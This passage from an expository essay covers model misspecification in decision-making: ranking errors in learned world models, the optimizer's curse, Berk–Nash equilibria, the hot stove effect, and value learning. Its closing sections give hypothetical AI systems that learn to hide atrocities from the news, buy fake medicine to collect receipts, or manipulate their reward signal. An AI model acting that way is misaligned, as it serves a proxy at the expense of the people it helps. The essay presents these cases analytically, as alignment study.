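The residual is again how much one-step errors inflate the model's estimate of a state's value, averaged over the states the policy actually visits.

Suppose a workshop's model leaves out an electricity bill of 0.1 a day, and γ is 0.99. If the workshop pays the bill every day whatever it does, the model overrates every policy by 0.1 × 100 = 10, so comparisons between policies are still exact. If the workshop pays only on days when its machine runs, the model overrates running the machine every day by 10, but running it half the (discounted) time by only 5. It therefore overstates the advantage of running the machine every day by 5, and ranks the two policies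 wrongly if running it every day is actually worse by less than 5.

Ariq and Ahmad turn the identity into a bound. Let c be a residual that both policies roughly share, which may vary from state to state, and let ε_A and ε_B be the largest departures from it under each policy. Then

error in the comparison ≤ [ε_A + ε_B + (range of c) × (share of visits on which A and B differ)] / (1−γ)

The two workshop policies share their residuals exactly, so ε_A and ε_B are zero. The shared residual ranges from 0 to 0.1 and the policies differ on half their visits, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, which equals the actual error. A ranking can therefore still be correct despite large errors if the errors are nearly the same everywhere, or if the policies visit nearly the same states. Regret cannot exceed the error in a single comparison, the one between the chosen policy and the truly best one.

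Robotics researchers rely on this kind of cancellation when they test policies in a learned video model instead of on a robot. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies in two such models. Both models made the tasks look easier than they were, but one tracked the real differences between policies more closely. The evidence is thin because each policy had only five real runs per task.

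*DreamTrue* (2026), another preprint, fits a straight line to the errors of a baseline model:

predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time gets a prediction of about 18 percent, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time gets about 91 percent. The baseline overestimated weak policies most because it often showed a robot completing a grasp that had actually failed. This part of the error does not change the ranking, because shifting all the predictions or rescaling them by a positive factor keeps them in the same order. Only the scatter of individual results around the line can reverse the order of two policies.

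Errors that grow with a policy's quality can do more damage, because they can change the ranking. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight robot policies from 300 starting positions, in a conventional simulator and in two learned models. One learned model ranked all eight in the same order as the simulator, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. The other underrated the three strongest policies, whose success rates in the simulator were 79, 82 and 85 percent, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Its predictions were therefore 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 percent, so the best of the three came last. If it had underrated all three by 18.3 points, it would have been less accurate but would have ranked them correctly.

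### A test with 45 policies

Ariq and Ahmad measured cancellation on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking robot. They used 45 policies for each body, taken from three learning algorithms, three random starts per algorithm and five stages of each training run. A model fitted to 500,000 recorded steps predicted each policy's return over 500 steps. They compared these predictions with 50 episodes per policy in the original simulator, which stands in for the real world.

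Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), was 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker. The model therefore put about 20 of the 990 pairs of policies in the wrong order for the cheetah and about 99 for the walker.

Cancellation seems to explain the good ranking only for the walker. When two walker policies came from the same training run, the error in their difference was 11 percent of their separate errors added together, compared with 67 percent for the cheetah. Ariq and Ahmad count both tasks as passes because they had set a threshold of 70 percent in advance. But two unrelated errors, normally distributed and as likely to be positive as negative, would also give about 70 percent. The cheetah model probably ranked policies well just because its predicted returns were close to the real ones. The predictions ranged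 from 40.7 to 111.8, and the real returns from 40.1 to 115.5.

Policies from the same training run should share more of their errors, since they tend to visit similar states. This held on the walker, where the model misordered 4.4 percent of pairs from the same run and 19.1 percent of pairs from runs with different random starts. On the cheetah, however, errors cancelled slightly less between policies from the same run than between policies from different runs.

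Starting two policies from the same position hardly made them easier to compare. If the model's errors for the two policies rose and fell together from trial to trial, much of the error would cancel, and a few real trials would be enough to measure the difference between the policies. But the correlation between the errors in these matched trials was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker. Matching lowered the standard deviation of the comparison by 2.5 percent for the cheetah and raised it by 1.9 percent for the walker. Ariq and Ahmad's selection method, which corrects the model's predictions with real trials, saved no real episodes on the cheetah compared with a method that used no model. On the walker it saved about a quarter, short of their target of half.

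Their explanation is that two policies soon diverge, so starting from the same point does not give them the same errors. The policies can still have the same average error, which is enough to rank them correctly, even if their errors in any single trial are unrelated.

Ranking finished policies is also easier than improving them. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps inside the model, which stayed fixed. Real returns fell by an average of 22.4 on the cheetah and 28.5 on the walker. Predicted returns also fell, but only by 4.6 and 17.5, so the model reflected only part of the loss. Predicted returns should have risen if the policies had learned behaviour the model overrates, which is the usual explanation for such a loss.

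One cheetah policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150 while its predicted return went from 372 to 373. If those figures are on the same scale as the averages, this policy accounts for about four fifths of the total loss across the ten cheetah policies, so the average is a poor guide to the other nine.

### Why a wrong model misorders some pair

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states, so a good ranking of one set of policies does not guarantee a good ranking of another. A value inversion can occur even among a few policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares three robot policies on 17 tasks. Cutting the computing steps per simulated frame to two made models trained only to reconstruct images rank Octo above OpenVLA, the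 reverse of their order on real robots.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that in a large enough set of policies some inversion is almost unavoidable. They compare two transition models for the same task, one of which can be the true one. The theorem has four conditions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are the same under both models.
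- Neither model is trivial, which would mean that it gave every policy the same value.
- The two models are not equivalent, which would mean that they agreed on every comparison, including ties.
- The set of policies contains an open set. This means that it includes at least one policy along with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the probabilities of its actions.

Under these conditions, the set contains two policies that the models rank in opposite orders.

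The third condition is weaker than the conclusion, because two rankings can differ without an inversion if one has a tie where the other has a preference. The theorem shows that when rankings differ in this way, there must also be an inversion somewhere. Its proof shows further that if two non-trivial models differ in their ranking anywhere, every open set of policies contains an inversion, however small the set is. An agent therefore cannot avoid inversions by considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or only policies that take the same action almost every time they reach a given state.

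The proof relies on small changes to a policy. Suppose a taxi driver's policy has two settings, how often she waits at the station by day and how often by night. Raising the first by 0.01 really adds 0.02 to the policy's value, and raising the second by 0.01 adds 0.01. Her model swaps these two effects. If she raises the first setting by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, she gains 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, but the model predicts 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. The old and new policies therefore form an inversion, even though the model correctly predicts that raising either setting helps.

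The gradient is the list of these effects, one for each setting, and it points in the direction that raises value fastest. Where neither gradient is zero, the true gradient and the model's gradient can be related in three ways.

1. They point in different directions that are not exactly opposite. Some small change then raises one value and lowers the other, as it does for the taxi driver.
2. They point in exactly opposite directions. Any small step along one gradient then raises one value and lowers the other.
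3. They point in the same direction at every policy in the open set. No small change then produces an inversion.

The conditions matter in the third case. A policy's value solves a set of linear equations (the Bellman equations), so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions line up throughout one small region, they line up everywhere. The value under one model then always rises when the value under the other does, so the models rank all policies identically, which the third condition excludes.

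The theorem puts no lower limit on the size of an inversion. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state task in which the largest possible value is 10. One pair of transition models could rank two policies in opposite orders by a margin of at most 0.66 in each model. For another pair, whose probabilities differed less, the maximum was 4.35. The researchers also derive how short the horizon must be to keep every inversion below a chosen size.

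Planning with a model can help even when an inversion exists. If the taxi driver follows her model's gradient, she raises the first setting by 0.01 and the second by 0.02. The model predicts a gain of 0.05, and her actual gain is 0.04. Following the gradient gives her no reason to make the change that would mislead her. The risk grows as she approaches the policy that her model ranks best, because the model's gradient may shrink to zero there while the true gradient does not. Changes with almost no predicted effect can then reduce the true value.

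The theorem applies to searches over an open set, so it does not cover a planner choosing from a short list of policies. The better model in *PrimeSim*, for example, ranked all eight policies without an inversion. Whether an inversion occurs depends on both the list and the model.

In 2022, Skalse and others published a more general result for mistaken rewards. On almost any finite list of policies, every reward function has a non-trivial counterpart that ranks the list differently without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that transition models have no such guarantee. Their counterexample has two states, each with one action that earns 1 and one that earns nothing. One policy takes the earning action in both states, one takes it in neither, and one takes it in only the first. The policies have the same order whatever the transition probabilities, so no transition model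 can rank them differently.

No transition model could misorder the three policies in this counterexample, so it is harmless in itself. But it rules out a guarantee that covers every finite list of policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which tasks and lists would allow a guarantee.

### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate among several options also tends to be too high, even if each option's estimate is right on average. Suppose two projects are each worth 100, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The higher estimate is 110 unless both are low, which happens one time in four. It therefore averages 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 90 = 105, which is 5 more than the chosen project is worth.

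Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Related ideas are older: *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces them to a 1971 paper on auctions and a 1984 paper on managers' decisions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that unbiased estimates produce no underestimate of the winner on average, for any number of options:

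(estimate − true value) of the chosen option
≥ estimate of the chosen option − true value of the best option
≥ (estimate − true value) of the best option

The first inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. Because the estimates are unbiased, the last line averages zero, so the first line averages zero or more. That average is above zero if the errors sometimes change the choice between options of different value or lift another option's estimate above that of the best.

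To find the size of the effect, suppose that n options have equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Let F(x) be the probability that one error is below x, and f(x) its density. All n errors are below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, so the largest error has density n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹·f(x) and averages

∫ x · n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx

The table gives the result, using Smith and Winkler's figures for up to 10 options. For more than 10, it uses the integral, which *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) also sets out.

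| Number of options | Average overvaluation of the winner | Winner's average estimate if each option is worth 100 and σ is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 111 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 117 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 165 |

The agent's choice does no harm here, because all the options are equally good. But overvaluation harms an agent that acts on the estimated value itself, for example by borrowing against a project's expected profit or by rejecting a safe alternative worth 120. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overvaluing a winner from regret, and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision maker wants to reduce.

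When true values differ, overvaluation and regret can move in different directions. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The overvaluation figures in the next table come from their 2007 correction, and the regret figures follow from the same assumptions.

| Gap Δ between options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overvaluation of the winner | Average regret |
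|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Overvaluation falls steadily as the gap widens, while regret is highest at a moderate gap, where mistakes are fairly common and lose a fair amount of value. The 2006 paper reported an overvaluation of only 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of an error in the simulation. The corrected figures show that overvaluation falls much more slowly than the paper reported.

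None of this is a reason to consider fewer options. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the best-looking option then averages 2.18 above the mean with 10 options and 3.55 with 100. In both cases, half of that is true value and half is error. With 100 options, the agent chooses a better option on average, worth 1.77 above the mean instead of 1.09, but is also more disappointed. Its regret rises too, from 0.45 to 0.73, because the best available option improves by more than the chosen one.

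Ariq and Ahmad also found that when they increased the number of candidate walker policies from 8 to 32, the normalised regret from trusting the model rose from 0.047 to 0.083. They regard this as the pattern of the optimizer's curse. Regret can rise in this way even while the chosen policies improve. On the cheetah, where the model was more accurate, regret fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001.

Shared errors weaken the curse, just as they help preserve a ranking. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, it raises the estimated value of every plan without giving any of them an advantage. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the overvaluation in the first table is multiplied by √(1−ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves it, to 0.77σ for 10 options.

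The optimizer's curse describes the average result when errors are unbiased, so a model with a strong downward bias can underrate even the option it rates highest. Of the three strongest policies in the *PrimeSim* comparison, the one the less accurate model rated highest did 12.7 points better than that model predicted. Smith and Winkler recommend that an agent with unbiased estimates apply a Bayesian correction before comparing its options.

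### A close fit can pick the worst option

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove three theorems showing limits on how far an agent can escape the curse by using only models that fit well. Their preprint, *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, is about models that screen candidate designs for costly experiments.

The first concerns R², a common measure of fit. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every option the average value. Suppose that half of 10,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and that a model predicts all of them exactly except for one worthless candidate, to which it assigns 1.1. Then R² = 1 − 4 × 1.1²/10,000, or about 0.9995. But the agent chooses the worthless candidate because it has the highest prediction, and so loses 1, the full difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

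A model can also predict values badly and still lead the agent to the right choice. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the model predicts 0 and 10, R² is −161, but the agent chooses the better candidate.

Ma and Zhao's second theorem shows that mean squared error cannot separate good models from bad ones either. Suppose that one candidate out of 100 is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. Model A's estimate for each candidate is 2 too high or 2 too low. It assigns at least 8 to the best candidate and at most 2 to any other, so the agent picks the best one and its regret is zero. Model B is right about every candidate except one of the worthless ones, to which it assigns 20. The agent picks that one, and its regret is 10, the largest possible. Both models have a mean squared error of 4, because the squared errors sum to 400 in each case.

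These constructions place the single large error where it does the most harm. Real models can make a similar error when they extend a simple rule into a region with little data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a misspecified model that recommends a dose of a treatment. In one version, the model predicts an outcome of 90 for that dose, but the actual outcome is 0, and another dose would give 100. The model is accurate on its data, which come from randomly assigned treatments.

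A common safeguard is to choose an option using one half of the data and estimate its value using the other half. This removes the curse when the errors are random, because the option was not chosen for having a high estimate on the second half. It fails in the misspecified example because fitting the same kind of model to similar data leads to the same mistake.

Ma and Zhao's third theorem generalises the σ figures in the first table. They call the overvaluation of the winner a selection tax. If the errors for N candidates average zero and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

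average overvaluation ≤ 2σ√(ln N)

even if the errors are correlated. For equal true values and independent normal errors, they also prove a lower limit that grows at the same rate. With 100 candidates, the two limits are about 1.5σ and 4.3σ, and the actual figure is 2.51σ.

The square root of a logarithm comes from the shape of the normal distribution. The share of errors above a level t shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2σ²). The largest of N errors tends to lie near the level that only one is expected to exceed, where N·e^(−t²/2σ²) = 1. Solving for t gives σ√(2 ln N). This limit grows slowly, since going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles ln N but raises the limit by only 41 percent. Halving σ halves the limit for any number of candidates, so greater accuracy does reduce the tax for normally distributed errors.

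The assumption that errors average zero for each candidate often fails for actual models, and the result then depends on which candidates the model overrates. Ma and Zhao trained two models by the same procedure to predict how well a classifier would perform with each of 576 settings. Each model overrated about a quarter of randomly drawn settings by more than 5 percent of the range of scores. The researchers then repeatedly took 1,000 random draws and selected the setting each model rated highest. The selected setting was never overrated by that much with the first model, but always was with the second.

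With so many draws from 576 settings, the same few settings win almost every time, which explains the all-or-nothing result. A random sample seldom includes those few, so Ma and Zhao recommend checking the options that the model selects. In another of their tasks, a search used a model trained only on the worse half of the settings. The model predicted a score of 0.43 for the setting it rated highest, but that setting actually scored 0.34. The best available setting scored higher than that by 38 percent of the whole range.

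## Errors that experience does not correct

An agent that picks an option because its model overrates it will usually get less than it expected, and can then lower its estimate. But experience does not correct every error. The truth may not fit any model the agent can consider, however much it observes, or the agent's own choices may keep it from observing the facts that would correct its estimate.

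### The closest wrong model

Suppose the farmer has read two studies of her climate. One puts the chance of a wet year at 0.2 and the other at 0.55, and she is certain that one of them is right. The true chance is 0.4, so her family of models is misspecified. She begins with equal confidence in both studies and updates by Bayes' rule. Each year, she multiplies the odds between the studies by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that year's weather.

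The statistician R. H. Berk proved in 1966 that the beliefs of such a learner concentrate on the models closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q(y) is the true probability of outcome y and Q_θ(y) is the model's, the divergence is

K(θ) = Σ Q(y) · ln [Q(y) / Q_θ(y)]

A model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is zero if all its probabilities are correct, and infinite if it rules out something that can happen. The true chance here is 0.4, so the study that puts it at 0.2 has a divergence of 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8), or 0.105. The study that puts it at 0.55 has a lower divergence, 0.045, so the farmer's beliefs settle on 0.55.

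Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason. On average, each observation adds the difference between the two divergences to the logarithm of the odds, so the odds in favour of the closer model grow exponentially. After 100 years, 40 of them wet, the farmer's odds are about 380 to 1 in favour of 0.55. (If the two studies were equally close to the truth, the odds would wander and her beliefs might never settle.)

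This learning makes her choices worse. At first she averages the two studies, puts the chance of a wet year at 0.375, values crop A at 50 and correctly sows crop B, which is worth 60. After about 30 years of typical weather, her estimate passes 0.5, and she switches to crop A and loses an average of 8 a year from then on. The study she rejected was further from the truth but would have led her to the right crop.

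### When actions shape the evidence

The farmer sees the weather whatever she sows. Often, though, an agent's actions affect what it observes, so the closest model depends on what the agent does, and what the agent does depends on its model. Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as a pattern of behaviour that satisfies two conditions:

- Every action the agent takes is best according to its beliefs.
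- Its beliefs include only the models closest to the truth, where the divergence for each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes that action.

In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and she sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price. She assumes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, 42 and 4, are outside these ranges. The table shows the revenue she predicts after charging only one price for a long time, and the revenue she predicts in equilibrium.

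| Price | True revenue | Predicted after charging only 2 | Predicted after charging only 10 | Predicted in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 68 | 54 to 60 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 66.7 |

If the seller always charges 2, only one of the demand lines she considers possible fits her sales, and it makes 10 look better. If she always charges 10, every line that fits makes 2 look better. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixture in which she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36. The line that fits best then has a = 40 and b = 3⅓, and the two prices look equally profitable. She keeps trying the high price forever and overestimates its profit by about 47, because high-price sales are too small a share of her data to have much effect and she cannot consider a line as steep as the true one. She loses an average of 48/36, or about 1.3, per period as a result.

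Even an agent whose family of models includes the truth can remain wrong if it never takes the action that would reveal its mistake. The farmer who never sowed crop A after its yield improved was in this position. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's beliefs are right about everything it observes but may be wrong about what would follow from actions it avoids. Esponda and Pouzo show that every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming when the family of models includes the truth.

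With a misspecified family, an agent can be wrong even about what it sees every day. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story told by Tversky and Kahneman, is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises poor ones. Each performance is independent of the last and of anything she says, so a poor performance is usually followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one. She does not allow for this, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and starts to criticise some good performances too. If the loss to her reputation from criticising a good performance is twice that performance's distance above average, Esponda and Pouzo's formula implies that she criticises about 81 percent of all performances.

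Some misspecified families of models still lead to the right choice. Suppose that tax rates rise with income, and a worker choosing how hard to work pays a quarter of her income in tax but half of anything extra she earns. If she assumes that tax is a fixed share of income, she thinks she keeps three quarters of any extra earnings, and works too much. If she instead fits a straight line that need not pass through zero, its slope matches the true tax rate on extra earnings near her usual income. The line is wrong about other incomes, but Esponda and Pouzo show that she works exactly the right amount.

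### Settling and switching

Esponda and Pouzo prove that, when payoffs include small random variations, if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They do not prove that it must settle, and in 1991 Nyarko had already given an example of a seller with a misspecified model who switches between prices forever.

An agent with a wrong model may switch between actions forever, so Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study how often it takes each action. These frequencies settle in some known examples of endless switching but not in others. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the frequencies always converge to an equilibrium if there are only two actions. When there are several equilibria, starting beliefs can affect which one is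 reached. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) considers a society that is certain of a wrong value for one quantity while it learns about another. The society's beliefs can converge to any of the equilibria the paper studies, and are almost sure to reach a particular one if they start close enough to it.

In the preprint *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) work out when each outcome occurs for an agent with two models and two actions. The agent uses Thompson sampling, so in each period it acts on a model drawn at random from its beliefs. The outcome depends on which model fits better under each action.

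Suppose a firm considers two models of its sales at price p. The high model predicts sales of 40 − 2p, which makes 10 the best price, and the low model predicts 32 − 2p, which makes 8 the best price. At a price of 8 they predict sales of 24 and 16, and at a price of 10, 20 and 12. The table applies Dai and colleagues' results to three possibilities for the firm's true sales and measures the loss against the better of the two prices.

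| True average sales | Sales at 8 | Sales at 10 | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 − p | 19 (closer to low model) | 17 (closer to high model) | Settles on 8 or 10 | 18 or 0 |
| 45 − 3p | 21 (closer to high model) | 15 (closer to low model) | Switches for ever | 9 |
| 42 − 2.5p | 22 (closer to high model) | 17 (closer to high model) | Settles on 10 | 6 |

In the first case, charging either price produces evidence for the model under which that price is best. Chance early results determine which price the firm settles on, and if it settles on 8, it permanently loses 18 per period. In the second case, charging either price produces evidence for the other model, so the firm's beliefs swing back and forth however long it learns, and it charges each price half the time.

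In the third case, the high model fits better at both prices, so the firm comes to believe it and charges the high price. It earns 170, but would earn 176 at the low price. Dai and colleagues list the regret for this kind of case as zero, but that is correct only when the better-fitting model leads to the better action.

Which case applies depends on the truth and the two models, not on the use of Thompson sampling. For larger families of models, Dai and colleagues give only sufficient conditions for settling or switching. They expect that an agent with many models will usually discard most of them.

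### The hot stove effect

A bad first experience can have a lasting effect even when the model is not misspecified. Suppose an option is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the alternative is a safe 0. A greedy learner tries the option once, then keeps using it only while the average of its results so far is above zero. If results are normally distributed, the first is negative 31 percent of the time, and the learner never tries the option again. That single result averages about −1.3, so the learner undervalues the option by about 2.3 on average and forgoes an average of 1 each time it takes the safe alternative. Other learners start well but give up after a later run of bad luck. In total, about 47 percent eventually abandon the option.

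The opposite error, overvaluing a bad option, does not last. If the option is really worth −1, the first result is positive 31 percent of the time, and the learner then tries it again. But the learner always gives up eventually, after an average of only 1.9 uses. Repeated choice therefore corrects the overvaluation described by the optimizer's curse, because the agent keeps seeing the results of the options it picks, but it does not correct the agent's estimates of options it wrongly rejected.

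Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.5 instead of 2, the first result would be negative only 2 percent of the time. Learners therefore abandon variable options more often than steady ones, even if they do not dislike risk. Denrell and March offered the effect as another explanation for behaviour that looks like a dislike of risk or change.

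An agent can underestimate an option even without avoiding it completely. A firm that prefers graduates of one university, for example, may still hire a few from another and underrate them. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that an average is biased downwards whenever good early results lead to a larger sample. In his example, a learner draws twice from an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws ten more times if the average so far is positive, or once more if it is negative. The extra draws shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, but shrink one of −1 only to about −0.67. As a result, the mean final average across learners is −0.14, and 59 percent of learners end with a negative average.

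This bias fades if the learner keeps sampling. Careful reasoning removes only part of it. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners with the right prior are correct on average, but that most of them still end up with an estimate below the prior average when the distributions are normal. The bias reverses if bad results lead to more sampling, as when a factory retests only the products that fail.

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested the effect with a computer game. Students saw beans of various shapes and speckles and chose whether to eat each one. Good beans added 10 units of energy and bad ones removed 10, but students saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. Afterwards, 88 students correctly identified 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones.

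The gap probably arose because people got no feedback on the beans they rejected, rather than because they paid more attention to bad outcomes. Fazio and colleagues tested this with 208 students, half of whom also learned what each rejected bean would have done. The gap disappeared for that half and remained for the others. In another version, some students gained 10 points for a good bean and lost only 2 for a bad one, while the others gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted more beans (73 percent against 63) and had a smaller gap.

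Students also tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, even when they received full feedback. The hot stove effect therefore explains why they undervalued beans they had rejected, but it does not fully explain their pessimism about new ones.

### What exploration can correct

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that does not look best in order to learn about it. How much the agent loses by exploring depends on how bad the action turns out to be and how long the agent spends on it. Suppose the option in the earlier example is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per use, and the agent has 100 chances to choose between it and the safe 0. The agent tries the option a number of times fixed in advance, then makes one choice for all the remaining occasions.

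| Trials before deciding | Chance of a wrong decision | Average loss over 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31 |
| 4 | 16% | 17 |
| 13 | 3.6% | 9.6 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 15 |

Thirteen trials are best here. With only ten occasions, the best number of trials would be three, because the agent would have less time to benefit from what it learned.

Learning from other people's actions can be easier than trying them oneself, as when a farmer looks at a neighbour's crop. But shared records can have the same bias as private ones. Denrell points out that when buyers avoid products with poor reviews, few people are left to correct an unfair review.

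Exploration is less useful if the agent feeds the results into a misspecified model. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), a preprint about learners that choose their own experiments, notes that such a model makes the resulting beliefs unreliable or biased. Experimenting would not help the farmer choose between 0.2 and 0.55, because she already sees every year's weather and neither figure is right. The firm in the second pricing case keeps exploring indefinitely, and its beliefs never settle.

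The seller in Esponda and Pouzo's example can do better if she explores by charging each price half the time and fits her line to those sales. She then predicts a revenue of 64 at the low price and 40 at the high one. She still overestimates revenue at the high price by 20, but she ranks the two prices correctly. To keep that ranking, she has to stop updating the line or keep charging the high price in more than one period out of every 36. Otherwise low-price sales will again dominate her data and the high price will look better.

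An agent can also compare results without using its models. If sales vary with a standard deviation of 1, a firm that charged each price for 100 periods and compared average revenue would almost certainly find the better one in all three pricing cases. However, this comparison covers only the prices the firm has tried. In the first case, the best price is 13.5, which would earn 182 per period instead of 170. To find it without trying many prices, the firm needs a model that can represent the true relationship between price and sales.

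## Values defined in terms of a mistaken model

In the examples so far, the agent knew what it wanted, and its model was wrong only about how to get it. The firm wanted revenue, which it could count even if its model had predicted the wrong amount. But sometimes an agent's goal is defined in terms of its model. Suppose a man burns incense to make his grandmother's ghost happy. If there are no ghosts, there is no true level of happiness for him to overestimate or underestimate, so his value error is undefined.

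### Valuing what the model infers

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) describes the general problem using an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Her utility function scores each way the world could be, and higher scores are better. Most of the variables in her model are latent, meaning she infers them instead of observing them. Even trees and cars are latent, because her eyes and ears receive only light and sound.

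People mostly value latent variables, and they value the real state of those variables, not their own estimates. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a convincing smile. However, she can act only on her estimate, and the variable may be out of her reach in several ways:

- **She may never observe it.** She can hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.
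- **She may never compute it.** To choose between two actions, she needs to work out only how their effects differ. She can therefore care about the happiness of people she will never meet or think about, without ever estimating it.
- **It may not exist.** Nothing in the world corresponds to a ghost or a perpetual motion machine.

A person's utility can depend on a variable that she never observes or computes. Her utility still has a true value that she will not learn, unless the variable does not exist, in which case there may be no true value. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model correspond to, and what "correspond" means. He thinks some variables clearly correspond to something. For example, the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an observer with a very different model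 could notice that examining one tree reveals something about others.

The problem matters in practice when someone else tries to help. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. If the pictures don't show it, she ranks that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves, they probably come from news broadcasts, and she ranks that world low. The system may then learn to prefer worlds in which atrocities stay out of the news.

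The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. This works only if her model can represent those actions and she can foresee what they would do. Wentworth points out that a premodern thinker's model might have had no way to represent genetic engineering.

The system also cannot simply infer her values from her choices. Suppose a donor receives a receipt for each course of medicine delivered to a distant village. She believes each course has an 80 percent chance of curing a patient, and she values a cure at 10. She will make the same choices as a donor who values each receipt at 8 and cares nothing about cures. The two behave differently only when their beliefs change. If they learn that one supplier's medicine is fake, the first donor stops buying from it and the second does not. A system that had attributed the second donor's values to the first would keep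 buying the fake medicine to collect receipts for her.

Wentworth concludes that the helper will inherit the person's mistakes if it uses her model, but that a better model may not contain the things she values.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

An agent that improves its own model can face this dilemma without any helper. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model allows for. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that depended on it. De Blanc's example is a program that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the program adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain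 atoms as distinct objects, and its goal then refers to nothing in the model.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. An agent with such a goal resembles the donor who values receipts. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the designer cares about changes in the world, the signal is only a proxy for them, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

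De Blanc instead translates the old utility function into the new model. His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent senses something that depends on that state. If U is the utility function in the old model, the utility of a state s′ in the new model is

U′(s′) = Σ φ(s|s′) · U(s)

where φ(s|s′) is the probability with which the new state s′ counts as the old state s. The sum runs over all the old states.

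To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second mapping, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of mappings with which each model best imitates the other. For each new state and each action, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Translate the new state into old states.
2. Use the old model to predict what the action will lead to.
3. Translate the prediction back, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

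The method makes the same comparison in the other direction and compares what the two models predict the agent will sense. It measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and adjusts the mappings to minimize the total.

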